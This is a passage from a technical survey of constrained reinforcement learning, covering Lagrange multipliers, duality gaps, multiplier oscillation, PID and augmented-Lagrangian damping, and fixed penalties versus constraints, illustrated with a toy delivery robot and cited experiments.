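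The disturbances can replace the coin toss. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between Safe and Fast once, at the start, and its starting position is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre line. If the position has no effect on reward or cost, the robot can use Fast from the left half and Safe from the right half. Its expected reward is then 5 and its expected cost is 4. If the position matters, the developer can divide the line into many narrow strips and alternate between the two policies from strip to strip, so that each policy gets a representative sample of positions.

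A policy that switches between narrow strips is hard for a network to represent. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, describe the same tension in supervised learning. Their zero-gap result relies on Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which requires that the developer can splice any two models, using one in some region and the other everywhere else. A class of models that allows every splice contains functions of arbitrary complexity, which cannot be learned from any amount of data. Rahimi and colleagues show that a class without this property still has a zero gap if it can approximate a spliceable class as closely as desired. They use kernel models whose permitted complexity grows with the amount of data, and their result doesn't require convex losses.

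### The right price and the wrong policy

With a Lagrange multiplier of 1.25, Safe, Fast and every mixture of the two have a Lagrangian of 5. A training run that returns Fast maximizes the Lagrangian, but its policy has a cost of 8, twice the limit. A run that returns Safe meets the limit but gets zero reward. Only the fair coin, which picks Safe or Fast with equal probability, solves the constrained problem, and maximizing the Lagrangian doesn't favor it over the other policies.

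Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the gap is zero, every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but not every maximiser is optimal for the constrained problem. They expect this to be common, because maximising the Lagrangian is a single-reward problem, which always has a deterministic solution, while a constrained problem often needs a random policy. When it does, a deterministic policy and the optimal random policy both maximise the Lagrangian.

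They illustrate this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle region. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 is optimal. If the multipliers for both outer regions are below 1, the best response is to spend half the time in the middle, the most that the available moves allow. If one region's multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best response is to stay in that region forever. When both multipliers are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the optimal multipliers don't help in choosing a policy.

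The dual function has a kink in such cases. For the robot, its slope jumps from −4 to 4 at a multiplier of 1.25. A multiplier is optimal if some weighted average of the slopes there is zero. Here the weights are equal, which corresponds to choosing between the two policies with a fair coin. As Rahimi and colleagues put it, dual information determines only an averaged vector of constraint values, not those of any one model.

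### Recovering a policy

Operations researchers call this recovering a primal solution. If a mixture is acceptable, they average the subproblem's solutions during the price search or compute the weights with column generation's master problem. If they need a single solution, they repair a relaxed one or branch.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the averaging is over policies, not network weights, and that finding a single network that behaves like the average is difficult. Even a mixture reduced to a few networks can use a policy like Fast for whole runs.

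Another remedy is to break the ties between equally good policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Each value of the Lagrange multiplier then has exactly one best policy, and the dual function has no kinks. After finding the final multiplier, the developer trains a policy with it and deploys that policy.

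In a simplified version, the robot chooses one of its three policies at the start, and the bonus applies to that choice. The best response gives each policy a probability proportional to $\exp\bigl((J_r - \lambda J_c)/\tau\bigr)$.

| τ | Cost at price 1.25 | Reward at price 1.25 | Cost at price 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.84 | 5.30 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.997 | 7.85 |

At the correct price, the robot now meets the limit exactly and loses little reward. A smaller bonus brings the reward closer to 5 but makes the cost more sensitive to errors in the price.

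Lu and colleagues prove their guarantees for policies stored as tables and for log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. For log-linear policies, a final accuracy of ε requires an approximation error of order $\varepsilon^4$ or less. The two earlier analyses they list for such policies require even smaller errors, of order $\varepsilon^8$ and $\varepsilon^{16}$. None of these results covers a deep network whose features change during training.

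Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave the ties in place and keep changing the multipliers after training. They train one policy that takes the multipliers as an additional input and learns the best response to each setting of them. In use, the system raises a requirement's multiplier after falling short of the requirement and lowers the multiplier after exceeding it, so the multiplier records past shortfalls. They prove that, with exact best responses, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and that reward is close to optimal when the multipliers change in small steps. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 time steps met the requirements.

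The delivery robot would alternate between stretches of Fast and Safe, so it could still exceed the limit for a while. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different way to add safety information to the state, argues that such a complicated construction is unnecessary. It also questions whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability 1.

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the constraint violation. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that this can close the duality gap for non-convex models and that the resulting algorithms converge to feasible, optimal solutions. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) explains that a linear penalty may be unable to follow the curvature of a non-convex problem, and that the squared term corrects this. It also reports better results with the squared term in fine-tuning language models.

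For the robot with single policies, a price of zero and a penalty of half the squared excess are enough to close the gap. Fast exceeds the limit by 4, so it loses 8 points and scores 2. Safe scores 0 and Middle scores 4, so Middle wins, which it couldn't do at any linear price. The gap closes because the bound falls to 4, and a single policy still can't earn the fair coin's reward of 5. The oracle's task also changes, because the square of an expected cost is not a sum of costs per step. Gradient methods can handle this by raising the price in proportion to the current excess, but a standard planning algorithm can't.

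### When the final model is good enough

In supervised learning, a sufficiently rich network may need none of these remedies. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) bounds both the error and the constraint violation of any model that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Let ν be the distance between an arbitrary prediction function and the closest one the network can represent. The duality gap shrinks in proportion to ν, by an earlier result of Chamon and colleagues, but the bound on the constraint values shrinks only with $\sqrt{\nu}$. If the other constants stay the same, making ν 100 times smaller makes the violation bound only 10 times smaller.

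One experiment used the COMPAS data and a two-layer network whose predictions had to stay nearly the same when a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85 percent of the iterations, but the violations were small. The final network was about as accurate as one picked at random from those produced during training, and it met the constraints about as well. Increasing the network's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

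The proof assumes that the main loss is strongly convex in the model's predictions, meaning it curves upwards everywhere. Without the restriction to networks, each price then has exactly one best prediction function. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure rather than strongly convex, which is why Safe and Fast can tie. The result therefore doesn't carry over to constrained reinforcement learning without something like an entropy bonus.

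Rahimi and colleagues drop the assumption that losses are convex and find that a constraint violation can then remain no matter how much data the developer collects. Its size depends on how far the constraint values implied by the dual function are from those that optimal models actually achieve. The violation is zero if the dual function has no kink at the optimal multiplier. The robot's dual function does have a kink there, at 1.25.

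## Why do multipliers and policies oscillate, and what stops it?

The robot's dual function has a kink at a price of 1.25, and a multiplier updated with a fixed step size keeps crossing it. Suppose the developer starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and trains the best policy for each price. Fast exceeds the limit by 4, so each round with Fast raises λ by 0.4. Each round with Safe lowers it by the same amount.

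| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Fast | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Fast | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Fast | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | Safe | 0 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | Fast | 8 | 6.67 |
| 7 | 1.6 | Safe | 0 | 5.71 |
| 8 | 1.2 | Fast | 8 | 6 |

From round 4 on, λ alternates between 1.2 and 1.6, and the policy alternates between Fast and Safe. The average cost approaches 4 and the average reward approaches 5, which is optimal. But whenever the developer stops, the last policy has either twice the permitted cost or no reward. A smaller step size doesn't help. With a step size of 0.01, λ ends up alternating between 1.24 and 1.28, but the policy still switches between Fast, with a cost of 8, and Safe, with a cost of 0.

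A guarantee for the average iterate can therefore hold while the last iterate never improves. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object to such guarantees for safety-critical systems because averages hide the oscillation. Developers usually deploy the last policy anyway, since a mixture requires storing every network.

As long as the oracle returns either Fast or Safe, no rule for updating the multiplier can fix the problem, because no multiplier value makes the fair coin the only best response. The policy has to change gradually, as a neural network does in training, though it can still oscillate.

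### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

Let the robot use Fast with probability $p = 1/2 + x$ and Safe otherwise, and let $\lambda = 1.25 + y$. The Lagrangian becomes

$$10p - \lambda(8p - 4) = 5 - 8xy.$$

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed and the reverse. The policy climbs the function and the price descends it. If both use the step size η, the updates are

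$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 8\eta\,y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + 8\eta\,x_k.$$

The eigenvalues of this update are $1 \pm 8\eta i$. Their modulus, $\sqrt{1 + 64\eta^2}$, is above 1 for every step size, so each step takes the pair further from the solution. At η = 0.01, the distance grows by 0.32 percent per step and doubles after about 217 steps. If the price update uses the new policy instead of the old one, the modulus is exactly 1, and the pair circles the solution without reaching it.

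The circling comes from a delay. The price rises as long as the robot uses Fast too often, so it is highest when $p$ returns to 1/2, and it then pushes $p$ well below 1/2. The price therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows the same 90-degree lag in training a neural policy for a simulated robot.

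A network that learns slowly adds to the delay. In the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, where an agent divides its time between regions, the policy should have switched regions when a multiplier passed 1. With gradient steps, it switched about 8,000 runs later, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime.

### Jumping prices in column generation

Column generation recomputes the price in every round, so it can jump any distance. Suppose the developer has only Fast, which can't meet the limit alone. A common trick is to add a fictitious policy with a cost of 0 and a very low reward, such as −1,000. The master problem mixes it with Fast, and the price is the slope between them, which is 1,010/8, or about 126. The oracle then returns Safe, and the price drops to 1.25. In a larger problem, a search at a price of 126 could return many very cautious policies that the final mixture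 never uses. If the fictitious policy had a reward of −10, the first price would have been only 2.5.

Lübbecke considers unstable prices a main reason why column generation tails off near the optimum. Operations researchers have several ways to stabilize prices, most of which keep the next price near one the researchers already trust.

The boxstep method restricts the price to an interval around the previous one. If the best price in the interval is at the edge, the interval moves in that direction. If it is inside, the search stops, because a local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum. In neural training, a small multiplier step size also keeps the price from moving far in one update, but it doesn't provide boxstep's stopping test, which requires exact values of the dual function.

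Bundle methods have no fixed interval. They penalise the squared distance from a centre, the price with the best bound so far. The ordinary multiplier update also solves a problem of this kind, since it minimises

$$-\lambda\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) + \frac{(\lambda - \lambda_k)^2}{2\eta}$$

over λ ≥ 0. But its centre is the latest price, good or bad. A developer who tried to use the best price instead could easily pick the wrong one. If a training run at a price of 0.2 gets stuck on Middle, it reports a dual value of 4, although the true value is 9.2. The dual function never falls below 5, so no accurate later run could beat the false value, and the centre would stay at 0.2 permanently.

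A third cure is to call the oracle at a weighted average of the new price and the earlier price that gave the best bound. Suppose the master problem contains Safe and Fast, so its value is 5 and its price is 1.25, and the best bound so far is 6, from a price of 1. The oracle is called at 1.125, halfway between the two prices, and returns Fast, which is already in the master problem. But the dual function at 1.125 is 5.5, so the gap still falls from 1 to 0.5. With equal weights, a round that adds no column always at least halves the gap. Some learning methods also average multipliers. For example, one version of Lu and colleagues' dual descent method averages all the multipliers and trains the final policy at that average. But if a neural oracle returns nothing new, the training run may have failed, and then the gap hasn't necessarily shrunk.

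The volume algorithm improves the subgradient method by also estimating each solution's weight in the optimal mixture. For the robot, the weights of Fast and Safe would each approach one half. The resulting mixture may violate the constraints slightly. The counterpart in learning is the mixture policy, which serves the same purpose but is much harder to store when each solution is a large network.

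One remedy that also works well in constrained training is to exclude prices that can't be right. In the paper mill, a 4-foot strip must be worth at least as much as a 3-foot strip, because the mill can trim the longer one. Adding such constraints to the dual problem greatly reduces the number of rounds on difficult cases. In constrained training, Safe similarly limits the robot's multiplier to at most 2.5. With this cap, the multiplier that climbed to 100 while the robot knew only Fast would have recovered in two updates instead of about 99.

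Lübbecke reports that neither bundle methods nor the older techniques are clearly better. Successful stabilisation usually reduces the number of rounds but makes each pricing problem harder on average. That added difficulty matters more when solving a pricing problem means training a network.

### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from control engineering. They treat training as a machine whose cost should stay at the limit, with the multiplier as the control knob. The standard multiplier update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which depends on the current violation, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the violation is changing. With $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$, the basic PID rule is

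$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\Bigl\{0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Bigr\}.$$

Suppose the violation has just fallen from 3 to 2 and $K_I$ is 0.1. Integral control still raises the multiplier by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A proportional term with $K_P = 0.24$ changes it by 0.24 × (2 − 3) = −0.24. The net change is −0.04, so the multiplier starts to fall while the constraint is still violated. This helps the policy stop near the limit instead of overshooting.

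The proportional term works like friction. If the robot's policy and price change continuously, with a policy learning rate of 1, an integral strength of α and a proportional strength of β, then

$$\ddot{x} + 64\beta\,\dot{x} + 64\alpha\,x = 0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. Without the proportional term, there is no friction and the weight swings forever. In the general formula, the curvature of the reward and cost functions also provides friction, but the robot's functions are linear, so they provide none. The derivative term uses the constraint's curvature to anticipate changes, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

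*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses a related controller without the derivative term and treats the network's training step as a black box. The approach relies on a higher multiplier lowering the constraint value. If the network is stuck on Fast, raising the multiplier does not have this effect, and no choice of gains will help.

### Why the proportional term works

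Control theory explained the damping but didn't prove that training would converge. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, supply part of the missing theory. For a constraint that must hold with equality, the augmented Lagrangian, with its penalty on the squared violation, has the same gradient as an ordinary Lagrangian with the price

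$$m_k = \lambda_k + c\,e_k,$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. The method updates λ by $\eta e_k$ after each policy step, so from one policy step to the next this effective price changes by

$$m_k - m_{k-1} = \eta\,e_k + c\,(e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

The first term is integral control and the second is proportional control with $K_P = c$. With matching starting points, both methods therefore produce exactly the same sequence of policies, including with optimisers such as Adam that use only gradients.

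For an upper limit, the methods can produce different sequences because they prevent negative prices at different points. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under standard regularity conditions, both settle at the same solutions. With a large enough $c$ and small enough steps, PI control converges to any strict local solution of the constrained problem if it starts close enough, whereas plain gradient updates can fail to converge to some of them.

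Near the robot's solution, the price is positive and the limit binds, so the equality case applies. The table shows how much of the error remains after each step when η is 0.01 for both policy and price.

| Penalty c | Error left per step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | circles forever |
| 0.1 | 96.7% | spirals inwards |
| 0.24 | 92% | settles without oscillating |
| 1 | 99% | settles slowly |
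| above 3.1 | over 100% | diverges |

More damping helps only up to a point. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien find that this trade-off holds in general, and suggest raising $c$ during a run, using schedules from augmented Lagrangian methods. The best value of $c$ depends on the unknown solution, so developers still have to tune it.

The equivalence requires one gradient step on the policy for each multiplier update. If training takes several steps at a fixed multiplier, only the first step matches the augmented Lagrangian. PPO normally takes many steps on each batch of data, so the theorem doesn't cover PPO with a PID multiplier, the combination that Stooke and colleagues tested. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the augmented Lagrangian itself.

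### Guarantees for the last policy

Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for two methods that update the policy and multiplier together. The first adds an entropy bonus of strength τ for the policy and a penalty of $\tau\lambda^2/2$ for the multiplier. These terms damp the oscillation until it stops, but they also shift the solution. The multiplier stops changing when the violation equals τλ, so with τ = 0.1 the robot's cost settles about 0.125 above its limit. A developer can compensate by training with a slightly stricter limit, and Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin can eliminate the final policy's violation.

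Their second method, an optimistic one, corrects each gradient by the amount it has changed since the last step, for both the policy and the price. In the bilinear example, the standard optimistic update at η = 0.01 turns the growth of 0.32 percent per step into a decrease of 0.32 percent. PI control with $K_P = 0.24$ is much faster because it can make the correction far larger than the step size. Ding and colleagues prove that the error of their optimistic method shrinks geometrically, but the rate depends on problem constants, which Lu and colleagues point out may be unbounded. Researchers have since tried optimistic updates on language models.

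The next table compares how the number of policy gradient evaluations grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, for policies stored as tables.

| Method | Output | Evaluations | Factor for halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain primal-dual | mixture | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 |
| Regularised primal-dual | last policy | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | last policy | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 |
| Dual descent with one policy step | last policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 |

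The augmented Lagrangian result comes from *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its proof for the tabular case assumes that a run can start in any state, which is rarely true of a robot. The result in the last row, from the same group's later work on dual descent, doesn't need this assumption but requires a nearly exact solution for the first price. With $K$ policy steps per price update, the exponent is $2 + 3/2^K$, so going from one step to two lowers it from 3.5 to 2.75, and further steps bring it towards 2. In this theory, a few steps give a developer most of the benefit of solving the subproblem fully.

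Many of these analyses leave out the problem of exploring an unknown environment. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses it for problems with a special structure.

The augmented Lagrangian method's advantage is less clear for neural networks. It converged smoothly in a small grid world where a plain primal-dual method oscillated, but on larger simulated control tasks, Lu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee.

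### Experiments with neural policies

Results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, PID lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th-percentile cost across runs from 64 to 83. Spoor and colleagues also compared PID with plain and fixed multipliers.

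Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tested PID with four learning algorithms on two driving tasks. They also tested their own controller, which continuously estimates the disturbances that push the cost up or down and counteracts them. Its target starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. The table shows the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded the limit.

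| Algorithm | Push: plain | Push: PID | Push: new | Race car: plain | Race car: PID | Race car: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PID reduced violations in seven of the eight cases and the new controller reduced them in all eight, but every method still broke the limit during more than a quarter of training. Some differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. For PPO on the race car task, for example, the standard deviations are 19 points for the plain multiplier and 25 for PID.

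Much of the improvement came from the gradually tightening target. In one comparison on the race car task, PPO violated the limit 33 percent of the time with the full controller, 65 percent without the tightening target, and 79 percent with PID. Zhang and colleagues describe their controller as robust to its settings because every setting they tried beat PID. But raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent, so tuning still matters.

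Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from another kind of jump. For a fixed policy, the price that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and the highest allowed price if the cost is above it. They replace this jump with a smooth rule,

$$\lambda = \beta\,(\bar{c} + m - d),$$

restricted to the permitted range. Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost and $m$ is a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high reward after the penalty. If all runs cost the same, the price becomes positive once the cost exceeds half the limit.

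Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the new rule lowered the share of training spent in violation from 38.7 to 6.7 percent on Ant and from 41.7 to 13.0 percent on Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. The cost also crossed the limit less often. The multiplier moved at least ten times as much per update, so a steady cost doesn't require a steady multiplier. Penalizing cost early explains only part of the improvement, because a simpler rule that also started at half the limit was still in violation for 24.8 percent of training on Ant.

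Unlike integral control, the rule doesn't accumulate past violations, so it can settle at the wrong cost. Suppose every run of Fast has a cost of 8 and β is 0.1, the default in the experiments. The price is then 0.1 × (8 + 8 − 4) = 1.2. Fast is still the best policy at that price, so the robot would stay at twice its limit. The fair coin would be a resting point only if β were 1.25/4, or about 0.31, which the developer can't calculate without already knowing the correct price. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this condition.

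They also used HASARD, a benchmark of six first-person games with three difficulty levels each. PID earned more reward than the plain multiplier in all 18 settings. It kept the average cost within the limit in 9 of them, against 3 for the plain multiplier, and never exceeded it by more than 5 percent. This is better evidence for PID than the car task. The new rule met all 18 limits and earned the highest reward among the methods that met them. However, in the easiest version of one game it earned 19.46, twice as much as PPO without a limit. A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained run must have learned the game poorly, and some of the other differences may also reflect how well each run learned.

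### Violations that cancel

Researchers often measure violations during training by regret, the total over all $K$ rounds. Two versions of this total can give very different impressions:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl\{0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr\}.$$

In the first sum, a round with Safe cancels a round with Fast. In 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, the robot uses Fast 502 times and Safe 498 times, so the first sum is 16, while the second is 2,008. After 4,000 rounds, the first is still 16 and the second has roughly quadrupled.

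In a simulator, the two numbers may not matter much if the final policy is good. For a robot that learns in a real warehouse, the second number is usually the better measure, because a cautious run doesn't undo an earlier collision.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm based on the augmented Lagrangian. For this algorithm, the second sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and so does the shortfall in reward, again without cancellation. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore only roughly doubles the bound, which rules out permanent switching between Fast and Safe. The algorithm could still produce an occasional bad policy, possibly in the last round. Lu and colleagues argue that the dynamic programming it uses to solve its subproblem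 takes too much computation for practical problems.

### Policies that keep switching

Cancellation can also be useful. Each multiplier update raises λ by at least η times the violation, so the violations in the first $K$ runs add up to at most the increase in λ divided by η. The robot's multiplier never exceeds 1.6, so with a step size of 0.1 the total excess is at most 16 units, or an average of 0.016 per run over 1,000 runs.

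The state augmentation method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues relies on this fact. It keeps changing the multipliers after deployment and never settles on one policy. During training, the developer samples many multiplier values instead of updating the multipliers, so the deployed policy can switch immediately, without the delay of 8,000 runs.

The method needs accurate cost measurements during deployment, because an unrecorded near miss wouldn't raise the multiplier. The larger of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' two tests was fairly easy. The agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, which left half of its time free, and it had no other reward to maximise. The test therefore shows that the method can meet several requirements at once, but it doesn't measure how much reward the method gives up to meet them.

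*Saute RL* adds the remaining safety budget for the current run to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. This prevents a cautious run from offsetting a dangerous one. In the car task, its average cost was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for the plain multiplier, and at least 99 percent of runs had no cost. The reward fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

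## Should a safety requirement be a constraint or a fixed penalty?

The simplest way to discourage harm in training is to pick a fixed weight $c$ and subtract $c$ times the cost from the reward. This is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. If the problem is not convex, the right weight may not exist. Even if it does, finding it can take many training runs. And because the weight doesn't specify how much cost is allowed, developers can relax the requirement without anyone noticing.

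### A problem that no weight solves

In a convex problem a fixed penalty can work, because the constrained optimum also minimises the weighted sum if the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with one variable to show what can go wrong without convexity:

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon .$$

As $x$ grows, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the answer is the largest $x$ that the limit allows. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, $x$ is about 0.64 and $\cos x$ is 0.8, so the Lagrange multiplier is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

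The penalised problem is to minimise cos x + c sin x. The objective's second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the curve bends downwards and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any weight $c$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which leaves the whole allowance unused, and at exactly 1 the two ends tie. Setting the weight to the multiplier, 0.75, doesn't help, because the correct answer then has a penalised value of 1.25, the highest in the interval.

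A weighted sum finds only solutions on the edge of the set of mixtures, which is also why it could not find the delivery robot's Middle policy. If the developer can accept a random choice, mixtures again do better than the best single solution. Choosing $\pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise meets the limit on average and lowers the expected objective from 0.8 to 0.4. The example therefore counts against fixed penalties mainly when a developer needs one deterministic solution.

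Plain gradient updates of $x$ and the multiplier also fail on this problem. The Lagrangian is concave in $x$ at any fixed multiplier, so gradient descent moves $x$ away from the answer even when the multiplier is correct. $x$ either oscillates or gets stuck at one end of its range, depending on ε. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier with PI control, after which $x$ reached the correct value within 1,000 steps for limits from 0.1 to 0.8.

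The damping has the same effect as a penalty on the squared violation, which bends the curve upwards near the answer if it is strong enough. The damping strength has to exceed about 1.95 for a limit of 0.6 and about 4.6 for a limit of 0.8, and this threshold grows without bound as the limit approaches 1. Ramirez and colleagues used 12. The constrained method solves a problem that no fixed weight can, but the damping strength it needs depends on the problem.

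### The cost of finding a weight

A developer who wants at most one collision in a hundred runs can set that limit directly as a constraint. With a fixed penalty, the developer can only find out through training which penalty weight keeps collisions within that limit.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the work of tuning a penalty weight with a small network that recognises handwritten digits and may keep at most half of its connections active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5 percent of them active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3 percent. Five more runs narrowed the range to a weight of 0.221, which gave 50.5 percent, close enough to the target for their purposes. According to earlier work they cite, a constrained method can reach the target in one run. However, training accuracy was at least 99.96 percent in all seven runs, so the run with a weight of 1 had already met the limit with no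 visible loss of accuracy. The search therefore shows that it is hard to hit an exact level, but not that it is hard to find an acceptable model.

Accuracy did suffer in a classification test. A linear model had to separate 400 points, half of them in class 0, while keeping its average predicted probability of class 0 at 70 percent or higher. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, both as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

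| Method | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Penalty, weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Penalty, weight 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Lagrangian, 15 of 20 step sizes | about 70% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 fixed penalty weights gave a result within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes for the Lagrangian method did. The other five step sizes were too small for the multiplier to reach the value it needed in time. The Lagrangian method was 84 percent accurate at the target. The penalty run that came closest overshot the target and was 74 percent accurate.

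As Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a finer sweep may well find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that hits the target. The multiplier settled at 1.83, so a fixed weight close to that would probably work. The test is therefore evidence about tuning, not a second case in which no fixed weight meets the target, and the ten-point difference in accuracy partly reflects the spacing of the grid. The test does show that training usually still solved the right problem when the step size was badly chosen, but solved a different problem when the weight was badly chosen.

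Updating the multiplier added 5.2 percent to the training time in this test and 1.6 percent in the digits test. Even the larger increase is far less than the time a second training run would take.

With several requirements, the developer has to choose the weights jointly. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 percent of the time. They then added two more requirements, to stay out of lava and to avoid running out of energy, each at least 99 percent of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, in every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced agents that met it, and many runs also did well on the main task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 combinations gave a good policy that met both requirements.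 With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A more efficient search than a grid would waste fewer runs, but the results still suggest that good weights become harder to find as requirements are added.

Limits can be hard to choose too. Roy and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train without constraints to learn typical values of the quantity they wanted to limit. They suggest limiting how often an unwanted event happens, because the meaning of such a limit is obvious.

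### Requirements that soften unseen

Suppose the delivery robot's developer wants faster deliveries and lowers the penalty weight from 1.3 to 1.2. This switches the robot from Safe to Fast and raises its expected cost from 0 to 8, but it looks like routine tuning in the training log. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 would also permit Fast, but any reviewer would see that the safety requirement had been loosened. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is a claim others can check and contest, while a weight doesn't specify what result would be acceptable.

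This argument about accountability supports writing down a limit more than it supports any particular training method. A developer could train with a fixed weight, publish the limit of 4 and reject every policy that exceeds it. A constrained method has the advantage of continually adjusting the policy towards the limit during training. But the final policy can still exceed the limit, so the developer needs the final check either way.

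### A tuned weight against automatic updates

Spoor and colleagues tested how often that happens. On each of eight tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, they trained neural policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and used the resulting curves to pick the best weight for each of two cost limits. They then compared this tuned weight with plain gradient updates and PID updates. They ran each setting ten times. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for three of the 16 combinations of task and limit.

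| Task and limit | Tuned fixed weight | Plain updates | PID updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.16, cost 4.75 | 41.80, cost 19.94 | 46.10, cost 23.37 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.80, cost 8.49 | 6.62, cost 9.06 | 22.34, cost 27.47 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089, cost 284 | 2,940, cost 315 | 3,366, cost 387 |

No method did best in every combination. Counting only methods whose average cost met the limit, plain updates earned the most reward in seven combinations, PID in six and the tuned weight in two. In the remaining combination, Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Overall, the tuned weight and PID each exceeded the limit in seven combinations, and plain updates did so in four. Plain updates never exceeded it by more than about 11 percent, but PID's cost on Goal was nearly three times the limit of 10.

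These results don't settle which update rule is best. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term and a very small integral gain, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly on Goal. The comparison also disadvantaged the tuned weight, which they read off a smoothed curve. On Circle it used only 4.75 of the 25 units allowed, so a lower weight would probably have earned more reward.

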